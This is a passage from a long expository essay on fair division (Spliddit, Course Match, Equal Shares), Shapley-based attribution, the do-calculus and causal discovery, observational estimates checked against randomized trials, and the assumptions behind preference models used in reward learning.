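Spliddit switched to maximum Nash welfare in May 2016. Its first method had met its fairness guarantee, but the complaint showed that this was the wrong guarantee to offer.

For three people, the new rule guarantees each person only half of their maximin share. In the 1,281 real problems that Caragiannis and colleagues recorded, everyone received their full maximin share more than 95% of the time, and nobody received less than three quarters of it.

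Rent is easier to divide than furniture because tenants can pay different amounts for different rooms. If a tenant's gain from a room is its value to them minus its rent, an envy-free division always exists. Procaccia gives an example of the explanation that Spliddit shows to a tenant, here the one who got the master bedroom:

| Room | Value to this tenant | Rent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master bedroom | $535 | $290 | $245 |
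| Basement | $64 | $554 | −$490 |
| 2nd floor | $401 | $156 | $245 |

The tenant can check the claim with three subtractions, without knowing how the algorithm works or what the others reported. But two rooms tie at $245, so if this tenant had undervalued the second floor by one dollar, the division would leave them envious. *Robust Rental Harmony* criticizes Spliddit for prices that tend to be "on the boundary of envy". This happens because Spliddit picks the envy-free division in which the worst-off tenant gains the most. To find it, the algorithm can shift rent onto the better-off tenants until everyone gains equally or one more dollar would cause envy.

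The existence proof also assumes that tenants can pay whatever the prices turn out to be. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) adds budgets and limits on rents, under which an envy-free division may not exist. Its algorithms either find one or certify that there is none. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) addresses another assumption, that the tenants have already chosen their apartment. Tenants who are still choosing need a different definition of fairness.

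### Guarantees as explanations

Procaccia argues that axioms should mainly be used to explain outcomes to the people they affect, whereas theorists usually write them to persuade whoever is choosing the rule. Envy-freeness can help explain an outcome because it concerns the actual division, but many voting axioms are unsuited to this. Monotonicity, for example, compares the actual election with a hypothetical one in which some voters ranked the winner higher, which gives a disappointed voter no reason to accept the actual result. Condorcet consistency can explain a result, but only if there is a Condorcet winner, as there almost always was in the national elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied.

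Procaccia's own voting website, RoboVote, illustrates the difficulty. One of its explanations begins with an estimate that voters ordered at most 2.4 pairs of alternatives incorrectly on average. Some users who had made important decisions with the site, such as choosing papers for a conference award, wrote to ask for a better explanation.

Cailloux and Endriss showed in 2016 that a chain of axioms can explain any result of the Borda rule. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Voting*, give a simple example. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C and one ranks C, B, A. One of the first two voters alone would elect A, by unanimity. The other two voters have opposite rankings, which cancel out and leave all three alternatives tied. The combined group should elect whatever wins in both groups, which is A. Peters and colleagues also limited the length of such explanations. They proved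 that the number of steps need grow no faster than the square of the number of alternatives, and that for almost every profile slower growth is impossible. The method is therefore practical only when there are few alternatives.

Procaccia believes that explanations make people more likely to accept a division, but concedes that he has only "anecdotal evidence" and a count of Spliddit's users, which had reached 124,000 by April 2018. That count doesn't measure how many people adopted the result. When the site launched, he told Spice (2014), in *Carnegie Mellon Project Uses “Provably Fair” Methods To Help People Split Rent*, that it would be a big win if 50 or 60 percent did.

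Experiments give his view mixed support. Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, let people bargain freely over how to divide goods. The bargainers mostly compared how well off each of them would be, and envy-freeness mattered only where other fairness criteria didn't apply. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, tested fair division algorithms on groups. They found that 30% of participants thought the results were less than fair for themselves, and 36% thought they were less than fair for the group. Some participants cared about altruism or had other ideas of fairness that the algorithms didn't account for, and some had trouble turning their preferences into numbers. In a second experiment, participants rated the algorithms' decisions as less fair than decisions groups reached by discussion.

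Lee and colleagues (2019) then tested explanations in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. Explaining an algorithm's fairness properties did not by itself make its divisions seem fairer. Showing people how the outcome followed from everyone's inputs raised perceived fairness for some and lowered it for others. Perceived fairness consistently rose when the group could adjust the division afterwards. This is better evidence than the number of users, and it weighs against the idea that a proof persuades people once they understand it.

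The choice among envy-free divisions also matters to users. On his website, Procaccia describes a study in which Spliddit users judged divisions of their own rent. The users considered the envy-free division that is best for the worst-off tenant significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free one. He and his co-authors conclude that envy-freeness alone is "insufficient" to produce results that people find acceptable.

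Spliddit went offline in 2022. Nisarg Shah and Soroush Ebadian have since restored it with what Procaccia calls a vastly improved algorithm for dividing chores. Freeman, Sikdar and Vaish had found that other algorithms met approximate fairness standards on Spliddit's data significantly more often than the one the site then used. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) uses data from the site up to June 2025, and *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) still describes the site as popular. Most of the problems in Spliddit's archive are small. *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025) counts about 3,000 divisions of goods by 2022, of which 1,847 had three people and six goods and only 16 had five people and five goods.

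### Course Match at Wharton

Course Match is a larger test, assigning about 1,700 business students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to as many as 350 courses each semester (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, *Course Match*, 2017). It replaced an auction in which students bid with fake money.

1. Students score each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together.
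2. Each student receives a budget of fake money, almost equal to those of others in the same group.
3. A computer searches for course prices at which every student can have their favourite affordable schedule and every course has enough seats.
4. Students receive those schedules.

If budgets were exactly equal, nobody would envy anyone, because each student could afford every other student's schedule. But there might then be no prices at which demand for seats comes close to supply. Slightly unequal budgets solve this problem, and Budish proved in 2011 that envy then never exceeds a single course, which is the same kind of limit as EF1.

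The theorem still allows some courses to be overfull. It bounds the sum, over all courses, of the squared number of seats by which each misses its target. In spring 2014 the bound was 1,404, roughly what two seats too many or too few in every course would produce. The search's actual error was much smaller, but Wharton couldn't exceed a room's capacity at all. Budish and colleagues therefore added two stages. The first raises the prices of overfull courses, and the second lets students spend up to 10% more than their budget on leftover seats. In autumn 2013 the first stage changed the schedules of 381 of 1,650 students, and the second changed 222. The fairness properties of the order in which students choose leftover seats remain an open question. Second-year students also get larger budgets by design, so the one-course limit never applied between years. The deployed system thus has a weaker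 guarantee than the theorem's.

Students liked it much better than the auction. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two answers on a seven-point scale.

| Survey question | Auction, 2013 | Course Match, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The registration system is effective | 24% | 53% |
| I was satisfied with my schedule | 45% | 64% |
| The system allows for a fair allocation | 28% | 65% |

The system's designers made this before-and-after comparison, which had no control group. The auction's effectiveness score had already fallen from 43% in 2011, so part of the rise may be a recovery from an unusually bad year. Seats in popular courses did become more evenly spread. The share of second-year students without a seat in any of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32% in autumn 2012 to 13% a year later. Budish and colleagues couldn't compare envy under the two systems, because bids in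 the auction did not reveal what students really wanted.

Before the switch, Budish and Kessler measured envy in an experiment, reported in *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?* (2016). They had 132 Wharton students report their preferences over real courses, computed schedules for them under both systems, and then had the students choose between pairs of schedules. Based on these choices, 36 students envied at least one other schedule under the new mechanism, compared with 50 under the auction. The advantage was larger when they measured envy from the reported preferences, which suggests that reporting errors reduced the benefit.

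Students contradicted their own reports in 15.6% of 1,661 choices, and 75.4% of students did so at least once. Most of the contradictions were mild. The contradiction rate was 25.8% when the reports put two schedules within 10% of each other in value, and 7.4% when the gap was over 50%. Budish and Kessler add in the published version, *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), that students had more trouble reporting how much they liked courses than ranking them. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) proposes correcting the reports by asking each student a few comparison questions. In simulations, ten questions raised average utility by 7% to 11% and the worst-off student's utility by 17% to 29%.

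The envy limit therefore holds exactly for the preferences students entered, but only approximately for their actual preferences. The approximation was still close enough to be useful, and *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several business schools have replaced bidding with the same mechanism. This doesn't settle whether a student could gain by misreporting on purpose. Students in the experiment found the mechanism something of a "black box", so Wharton's gains in perceived fairness can't have depended on everyone understanding why their schedule was fair.

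### Equal Shares in city budgets

Some cities let residents vote on which local projects to fund. The usual method funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend $1,000. Sixty live in the north and all support the same four projects, which cost $250 each. Forty live in the south and support one project, which costs $400. The northern projects get the most votes and use up the whole budget.

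The Method of Equal Shares gives each resident $10 to spend only on projects they support. The southerners have $400 in total and can pay for their project. The northerners have $600, enough for two of theirs. This leaves $100 unspent, so a city also needs a rule for leftovers. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) proved in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* that the method satisfies extended justified representation up to one project. Roughly, if a group agrees on projects that its share of the money could buy, at least one member does as well as those projects would allow, or would do so if one more project were funded.

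This kind of guarantee added almost nothing in the simulated committee elections of Caiata and colleagues. It can add more in city budgets, where the usual method can give everything to the largest bloc. The Polish town of Wieliczka adopted Equal Shares in 2023, and the Swiss city of Aarau followed later that year. Aarau funded 17 projects, whereas the usual method would have funded 7 from the same votes. Equal Shares favours cheap projects, so the higher count is weak evidence of fairness. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence that the winning projects in Aarau represented more parts of the city and a broader range of voters' preferences.

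### From taxi fares to model explanations

The *Shapley value* divides a joint cost or gain according to what each participant adds. Spice's *Spliddit.org Site Implements a Nobel Laureate's Insights To Split Cab Fares* reported that Spliddit used it for taxi fares. Suppose three people live along one road and would pay $12, $24 and $36 to ride home alone. A shared ride costs $36. Each person's share is the amount they add to the fare when they join the ride, averaged over all six possible joining orders. The person with the $12 trip adds $12 when joining first and nothing otherwise, which averages $4. The same calculation gives $10 for the person with the $24 trip and $22 for the person with the $36 trip.

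Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, all of which are sensible requirements for splitting a bill. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), participants who contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), those who add nothing get nothing, and when two problems are combined, each participant's share is the sum of their shares in the two problems (additivity).

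Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their method, SHAP, treats a model's input features as the participants and its prediction as the amount to divide. If an applicant gets a high credit score, SHAP assigns part of the score to income, part to age and so on. The uniqueness theorem applies once someone has decided what the model would predict without a given feature, and the axioms don't determine that modelling choice.

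People often use such attributions to guess what would happen if a feature changed. Consider a model with income as its only input, an average score of 0.5 and a score of 0.7 for one applicant. Efficiency requires the attribution to income to be 0.2, the whole difference from the average. If this applicant earned slightly more, the score might rise or fall. The attribution would be 0.2 in either case, so it doesn't show which would happen.

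*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is linear and complete (the same requirement as efficiency), including SHAP and integrated gradients. For sufficiently rich classes of models, which include most neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, such as whether changing a feature would change the prediction or whether the model relies on an irrelevant feature. The theorem doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question first. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can then answer it better than a complex attribution method.

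The Shapley value of training data has a similar problem. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats training examples as the participants and a model's accuracy as the gain, and developers can use the resulting values to decide which examples to keep. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang et al., 2024) proves that without further assumptions about how accuracy depends on the data, this can work no better than choosing at random, but also identifies a class of cases in which selecting by Shapley value is optimal. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) drops the efficiency axiom, because finding mislabelled examples doesn't require dividing a total, and gets better results on tasks such as this.

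A guarantee of this sort is useful to the person affected if it is about their own outcome, so that they could verify it, and if it is the property they need. The tenant's explanation meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the tenant wants a room they wouldn't trade. SHAP's attributions also meet the first, since anyone can add them up, but they don't meet the second when a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. Pareto optimality of a reward model can be checked for any pair of responses on which all annotators agree, but it is of little use to someone whose complaint is about a pair on which the annotators disagreed.

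## Causal theorems and the assumptions they rest on

Causal inference is the study of what an action would bring about. It deals with quantities that nobody has observed, such as how many patients would have recovered if all of them had taken a drug. A tenant, by contrast, can check a rent division with three subtractions because every number needed is on the screen. Theorists have proved unusually complete results about when data can answer causal questions. But for forty years practitioners have compared their answers with experiments, and the answers have often been wrong even when the mathematics was right.

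### Causal graphs and the do-calculus

A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for an *intervention* that sets the variable X to the value x from outside. The intervention deletes every arrow into X from the graph and keeps the others. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to have X = x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set X to x for everybody.

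Pearl introduced the *do-calculus* in 1995. It consists of three rules for rewriting such expressions, and the conditions for using them depend on *d-separation*. A set of variables blocks a path between two others in either of two cases:

- The path contains a chain (A → M → B) or a fork (A ← M → B) whose middle variable M is in the set.
- The path contains a collider (A → M ← B), and neither M nor anything M affects is in the set.

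A set of variables d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* gives the rules as follows, where each letter can stand for several variables.

1. Ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X.
2. Treating an action as an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z.
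3. Ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those Z variables that do not affect any variable in W, directly or indirectly.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, some of whom took a drug.

| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
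|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 120 | 108 (90%) | 480 | 384 (80%) |
| Severe | 320 | 160 (50%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All | 440 | 268 (61%) | 560 | 408 (73%) |

The drug looks harmful overall but helpful in each group. Assume that severity (Z) affects both who takes the drug (X) and who recovers (Y), that the drug may affect recovery, and that no unrecorded factor affects any two of these. Ordinary probability gives

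$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P(z \mid do(x))$$

Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, z), because severity blocks the only path left between drug and recovery once we delete the arrow out of the drug. Rule 3 turns the second into P(z), because the drug does not affect severity. The result is the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

With the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Without it, the rate would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The drug raises the recovery rate by 14 percentage points.

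Now suppose that doctors recorded severity a week after treatment began, and that the drug made many illnesses severe. The arrow then runs from drug to severity, no common cause remains to adjust for, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), so the drug lowers recovery from 73% to 61%. The table is the same in both cases, and more records of these three variables could not favour one graph over the other, since each graph can produce any table. Whether the drug helps or harms depends on the direction of that arrow, which has to be determined from when the doctors recorded severity.

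### What completeness means

Some effects can't be computed from observational data. Suppose half the patients take a drug, and all of them recover while none of the others do. The drug may cure everyone, or it may do nothing and unrecorded good health may lead people both to take it and to recover. Both explanations fit a graph in which a hidden variable affects drug and recovery, and both produce identical data. But if everyone took the drug, all patients would recover under the first explanation and only half under the second.

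An effect is *identifiable* if any two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution agree on it. Pearl conjectured that his rules could derive every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved this in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently, then extended their result to effects within subgroups in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006). So if the rules cannot remove every *do* from an expression, no other method can compute it from the same graph and data. Someone who wants an answer has to run an experiment, measure more variables or assume more, for example that all the relationships are linear.

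The proofs also give an algorithm. Shpitser and Pearl's version takes a graph and returns either a formula for the effect or a *hedge*, which is a part of the graph whose presence means no formula exists. Huang and Valtorta show that the first rule follows from the other two.

In a 2012 lecture, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl said that this work "closes the chapter" on identifying effects without assumptions about the form of the relationships. That holds for the original problem, in which one dataset covers all the measured variables. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives a counterexample for collections of separate datasets. It has four measured variables and three datasets, each covering two of the variables. Together, the datasets determine the joint distribution of another pair of variables, but no sequence of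 the do-calculus rules derives it. A failed derivation therefore proves impossibility only for the kinds of data that a completeness theorem covers.

Theorists have also axiomatized *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened under a different action. Galles and Pearl gave a complete set of axioms for models with a fixed, known causal order, and Joseph Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, extended it to three more general classes of models. One of the axioms is that if setting X to x would give W the value w, then also forcing W to w changes nothing else. This axiom is a logical statement about the models rather than a value judgment like Arrow's, but a given system may not behave like the models' equations. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) points out that both earlier papers failed to require two variables in one axiom to be different.

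### Learning the graph from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms try to learn the graph itself from data, which requires assumptions that connect arrows with correlations. Under the *Markov condition*, variables that are d-separated in the graph are statistically independent in the data. *Faithfulness* is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation. Many algorithms also assume *causal sufficiency*, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes causal sufficiency as inevitably violated in the real world.

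Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. Suppose an exercise programme directly lowers people's weight by two kilos but also raises their appetite, which adds two kilos. The programme and weight are then uncorrelated, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness wrongly deletes the arrow between them. Among people with the same appetite, however, the programme and weight are correlated, and the only graph without that arrow that fits this pattern has weight affecting appetite. The algorithm therefore also reverses the true arrow from appetite to weight.

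The usual defence is that exact cancellation almost never happens. Let a be the programme's effect on appetite, b the effect of appetite on weight and c the programme's direct effect on weight. The total effect is ab + c. If all three are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the total is exactly zero with probability zero. But it is within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time, and a sample of 100 people is too small to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from none. Larger graphs have many more sets of paths that might nearly cancel.

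Algorithms that work with finite samples need *strong faithfulness*, the assumption that every relevant correlation is either zero or larger than some threshold. Uhler and colleagues proved in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013) that violations of this assumption take up a positive share of the parameter space, and that this share can be "surprisingly large".

Some causal discovery algorithms are *pointwise consistent*, meaning that for any one faithful distribution, their error disappears as the sample grows. A user would want *uniform consistency*, which guarantees that some sample size is large enough whatever the distribution. In 2003, Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved that no procedure has this property if unmeasured common causes are possible. For every sample size, there are two distributions that the data can't tell apart but that imply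 different causal effects. So although a pointwise consistent algorithm will eventually find the right answer, a user can't know when they have enough data to trust the result.

### Benchmarks for causal discovery

Since real causal graphs are rarely known, researchers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a flaw in these tests. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. If X has variance 1, Y is 1.5X plus noise, and Z is 1.5Y plus noise, with each noise term having variance 1, then the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 3.25 and about 8.3. Sorting by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

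Reisach and colleagues showed that this pattern explains the high scores of some well-known algorithms, and that a simple sorting baseline matches them. In real data, variance depends on the units used. For example, the variance of a length is 10,000 times larger in centimetres than in metres. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, the same algorithms failed to find the true graph, or even one statistically equivalent to it.

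Gene editing lets researchers test algorithms on real interventions. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two datasets of about 163,000 human cells each. Experimenters had suppressed one gene per cell, covering 622 genes in one dataset and 383 in the other. An algorithm has to return a list of gene pairs in which the first gene affects the second. Nobody knows the full correct list, so *CausalBench* scores the algorithms against databases of known interactions and against the changes seen in cells withheld from the algorithms.

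In theory, data from interventions narrow down the possible graphs, and algorithms that use them do better on synthetic benchmarks. On the real cells, they did no better than algorithms that used only observational data. Methods derived from causal theory also did not outperform methods without that basis. Chevalley and colleagues attribute this partly to poor scalability. Cells may also violate the algorithms' assumptions, because genes can regulate each other in loops, which an acyclic graph rules out.

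A poor result on this test could mean that the algorithm is bad or that the reference graph is incomplete. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled physical devices, described in *The Causal Chambers*, to avoid this problem. The physics is well understood, the computer can easily carry out interventions, and the researchers validated a causal graph of each device by experiment. An algorithm that fails on these devices has failed on a real system with a known graph, although the devices are much simpler than a cell.

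### Estimates compared with randomized trials

More often, researchers want to estimate the size of one effect, and they assume the structure. They usually assume *unconfoundedness*, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is as good as random. They also need *overlap*, meaning that for every kind of treated person there are comparable untreated people. A randomized trial satisfies both by design, so researchers can use its result to check an estimate made without randomization.

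In a classic 1986 study, the economist Robert LaLonde compared estimates from a randomised trial with estimates from survey data. The National Supported Work programme had randomly offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects. Based on the trial, the training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The new estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two surveys.

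Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods on a well-known subset of the men, after removing people who had no counterpart in the other group. With one survey, all the methods gave estimates close to the trial's figure of $1,911. With the other, the methods again roughly agreed with one another, but every estimate was negative, while the trial's figure for those men was $306. Because the samples were small, that difference was within the margin of error.

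Without the trial, nobody could have known which survey to believe. Imbens and Xu therefore ran a *placebo test*, in which they estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, and the randomized comparison gave an estimate close to zero. Every estimate based on the surveys was large and negative, even with the survey that had reproduced the trial's result. This is evidence against unconfoundedness but doesn't refute it, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, and the placebo test can't adjust for them because they are its outcome. Passing the test wouldn't prove the assumption either, and Imbens and Xu call it "fundamentally untestable". Researchers can still use such tests to distinguish promising cases from poor ones. For example, placebo tests strongly supported the assumption in a study of Massachusetts lottery players that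 had six years of earnings data from before the win.

Richer data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) had over 5,000 pieces of information per user for 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. They ignored the experiments' control groups and compared users who saw an ad with users who were eligible but didn't see it. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome, as estimated from the experiments and by two adjustment methods.

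| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning has been proven to estimate the effect correctly if unconfoundedness holds. It reduced the error, but its median lift estimate for final outcomes was still almost five times too high. Gordon and colleagues attribute this error more to the data than to the method. Facebook runs a separate auction for each opportunity to show an ad, using details that it doesn't store. Those details also help predict who will buy, and thousands of other variables couldn't replace them.

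Medicine has had better results. The RCT-DUPLICATE initiative used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials, selected from those that seemed possible to imitate. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss) reports that the researchers registered each protocol before looking at outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 106 pairs of trials and imitations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The last column below shows the share of pairs in which the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

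| Pairs of trial and imitation | Number | Correlation of effects | Statistically compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, others | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Broader review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Broader review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Wang and Schneeweiss defined closeness after seeing the results, so their split is weak evidence. The broader review applied the same criteria and found the same pattern. Many failures came from answering a slightly different question. For example, insurance claims have no placebo group, so researchers often compare an expensive new drug with a cheap old one. The claims also contain little about patients' wealth. In the SAVOR-TIMI trial, a diabetes drug had no effect on cardiovascular risk compared with a placebo, but the imitation suggested a 19%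 reduction.

The initiative also predicted the results of seven trials before they were known. According to slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), six now have results, and four were within two standard errors of the prediction. One of the four ended early with an estimate so imprecise that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. The presenters propose imitating a finished trial first, then using the same data and design for a new question and correcting for the error found the first time. Their slides label as "Untestable assumption!" the premise that the error will be similar.

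All these comparisons identified causal effects by adjusting for measured variables, the simplest method, and none needed the full do-calculus. This fits Guido Imbens's view in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020) that economists make limited use of graphs partly because the literature on them concentrates on identification in small invented models and lacks convincing applications to real economic problems.

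Pearl argues that graphs let people see what they are assuming. His example is mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Researchers who wrote their assumptions without graphs, in a notation he calls "rather opaque", required a single set of background variables that would make both the treatment and the intermediate variable as good as random. The graph shows that two different sets can be enough, and that the effect is sometimes identifiable even when no single set exists. Both sides of the argument can be right, because a graph can show that an analysis needs to assume less than its users thought without giving any reason to believe the assumptions it still needs.

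### Preference data as observational data

A reward model has to predict which new responses from a language model people would prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a causal problem. The comparisons used to fit a reward model are often observational, because nobody randomized the features of the responses or who judged them.

Overlap fails if the longer response is also the more accurate one in every comparison. A reward that depends on length then fits the data exactly as well as one that depends on accuracy, but the two score a long answer full of mistakes differently. More comparisons of the same kind won't help. Unlike LaLonde, developers can create the missing cases by writing pairs that differ only in length or only in accuracy.

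Unconfoundedness matters when annotators judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Suppose experts ask 80% of the programming questions in the data and choose the shorter answer 75% of the time, while beginners ask the rest and choose it 25% of the time. Overall, annotators choose the shorter answer in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of comparisons. A reward model whose only inputs are the question and the responses will learn to favor short answers to programming questions, even though the preference depends on the annotator's expertise. Assigning questions to annotators at random would remove the link between expertise and question topic.

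Random assignment doesn't make the annotators resemble the eventual users. Pearl discusses the same problem in applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, one can weight the trial's effect at each age by New York's age distribution. If only 30% of users' programming questions come from experts, the same calculation gives 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40% preferring the shorter answer, so most users would prefer the longer one.

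That correction requires a record of who is an expert. If there is none, and each annotator judged only one pair, the 65% figure is equally consistent with a population in which everyone picks the shorter answer 65% of the time. The prediction for users would then be 65%, and the data would give no reason to prefer it to 40%. A theorem that the fitting procedure recovers the annotators' average preference would be correct in both cases.

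Someone relying on such a theorem should identify which assumption would change the conclusion if it were false, and what data could contradict it. Ordinary comparisons can contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which implies that if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, about 88% prefer A to C. But testing whether users share the annotators' preferences requires comparisons made by users, no matter how many annotators the developers hire.

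## Whether people choose as preference models assume

Theorems about reward learning often assume the Bradley-Terry model. This model describes how people choose, so observation can refute it, unlike Arrow's conditions, which are value judgments. Psychologists have tested such models for more than half a century.

### Luce's choice axiom

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the model's form to a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce's axiom concerns someone who may face a long menu T or a shorter menu S with some of the same options. The chance of picking x from S must equal the chance of picking x from T, given that the pick from T is one of the options in S:

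$$P_S(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{\sum_{z \in S} P_T(z)}$$

Assume that every option has some chance. Dividing the formula for x by the formula for y cancels the sum:

$$\frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(y)} = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_T(y)}$$

The odds between two options are therefore the same whatever other options are available. If the short menu contains only x and y, the chance of picking x is P_T(x) / (P_T(x) + P_T(y)). If we write r(x) for the logarithm of P_T(x), this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

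The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the predicted probability of driving falls from a half to a third.

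Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this fault, because all three pairs split 50–50 and equal scores fit them perfectly. The fault appears when the copies differ slightly. Suppose the blue bus is a few pence cheaper, so that 95% of people choose it over the red bus. They split evenly between the red bus and the car, and 52% choose the blue bus over the car. Because the red bus and the car tie, Bradley-Terry would require that last figure to be 95% as well. Fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the model predicts that 80% prefer the blue bus to the red one, 67% prefer the blue bus to the car, and 65% prefer the car to the red bus. It therefore scores the red bus well below the car, although people choose each equally often. The same error could occur with two drafts of an answer, one with a typo corrected, when annotators compare both with a quite different answer.

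### Tversky's gambles

Two weaker conditions allow for choosers who don't follow Luce's axiom. Let p(A, B) be the chance of choosing A over B, and suppose p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(A, C) to be at least one half.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

Bradley-Terry satisfies both, because A's lead in score over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C. Any model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from one distribution also satisfies both.

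In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to find people who violate even the weak condition. He offered them pairs from a set of five gambles and repeated each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell a little. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe the habit that Tversky expected to produce violations. Someone might ignore a difference of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is larger. That person prefers each gamble to the next one, but prefers the fifth to the first. Several of Tversky's participants violated the weak condition significantly.

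Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such patterns don't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. In their example, a student called Jim repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from all three days.

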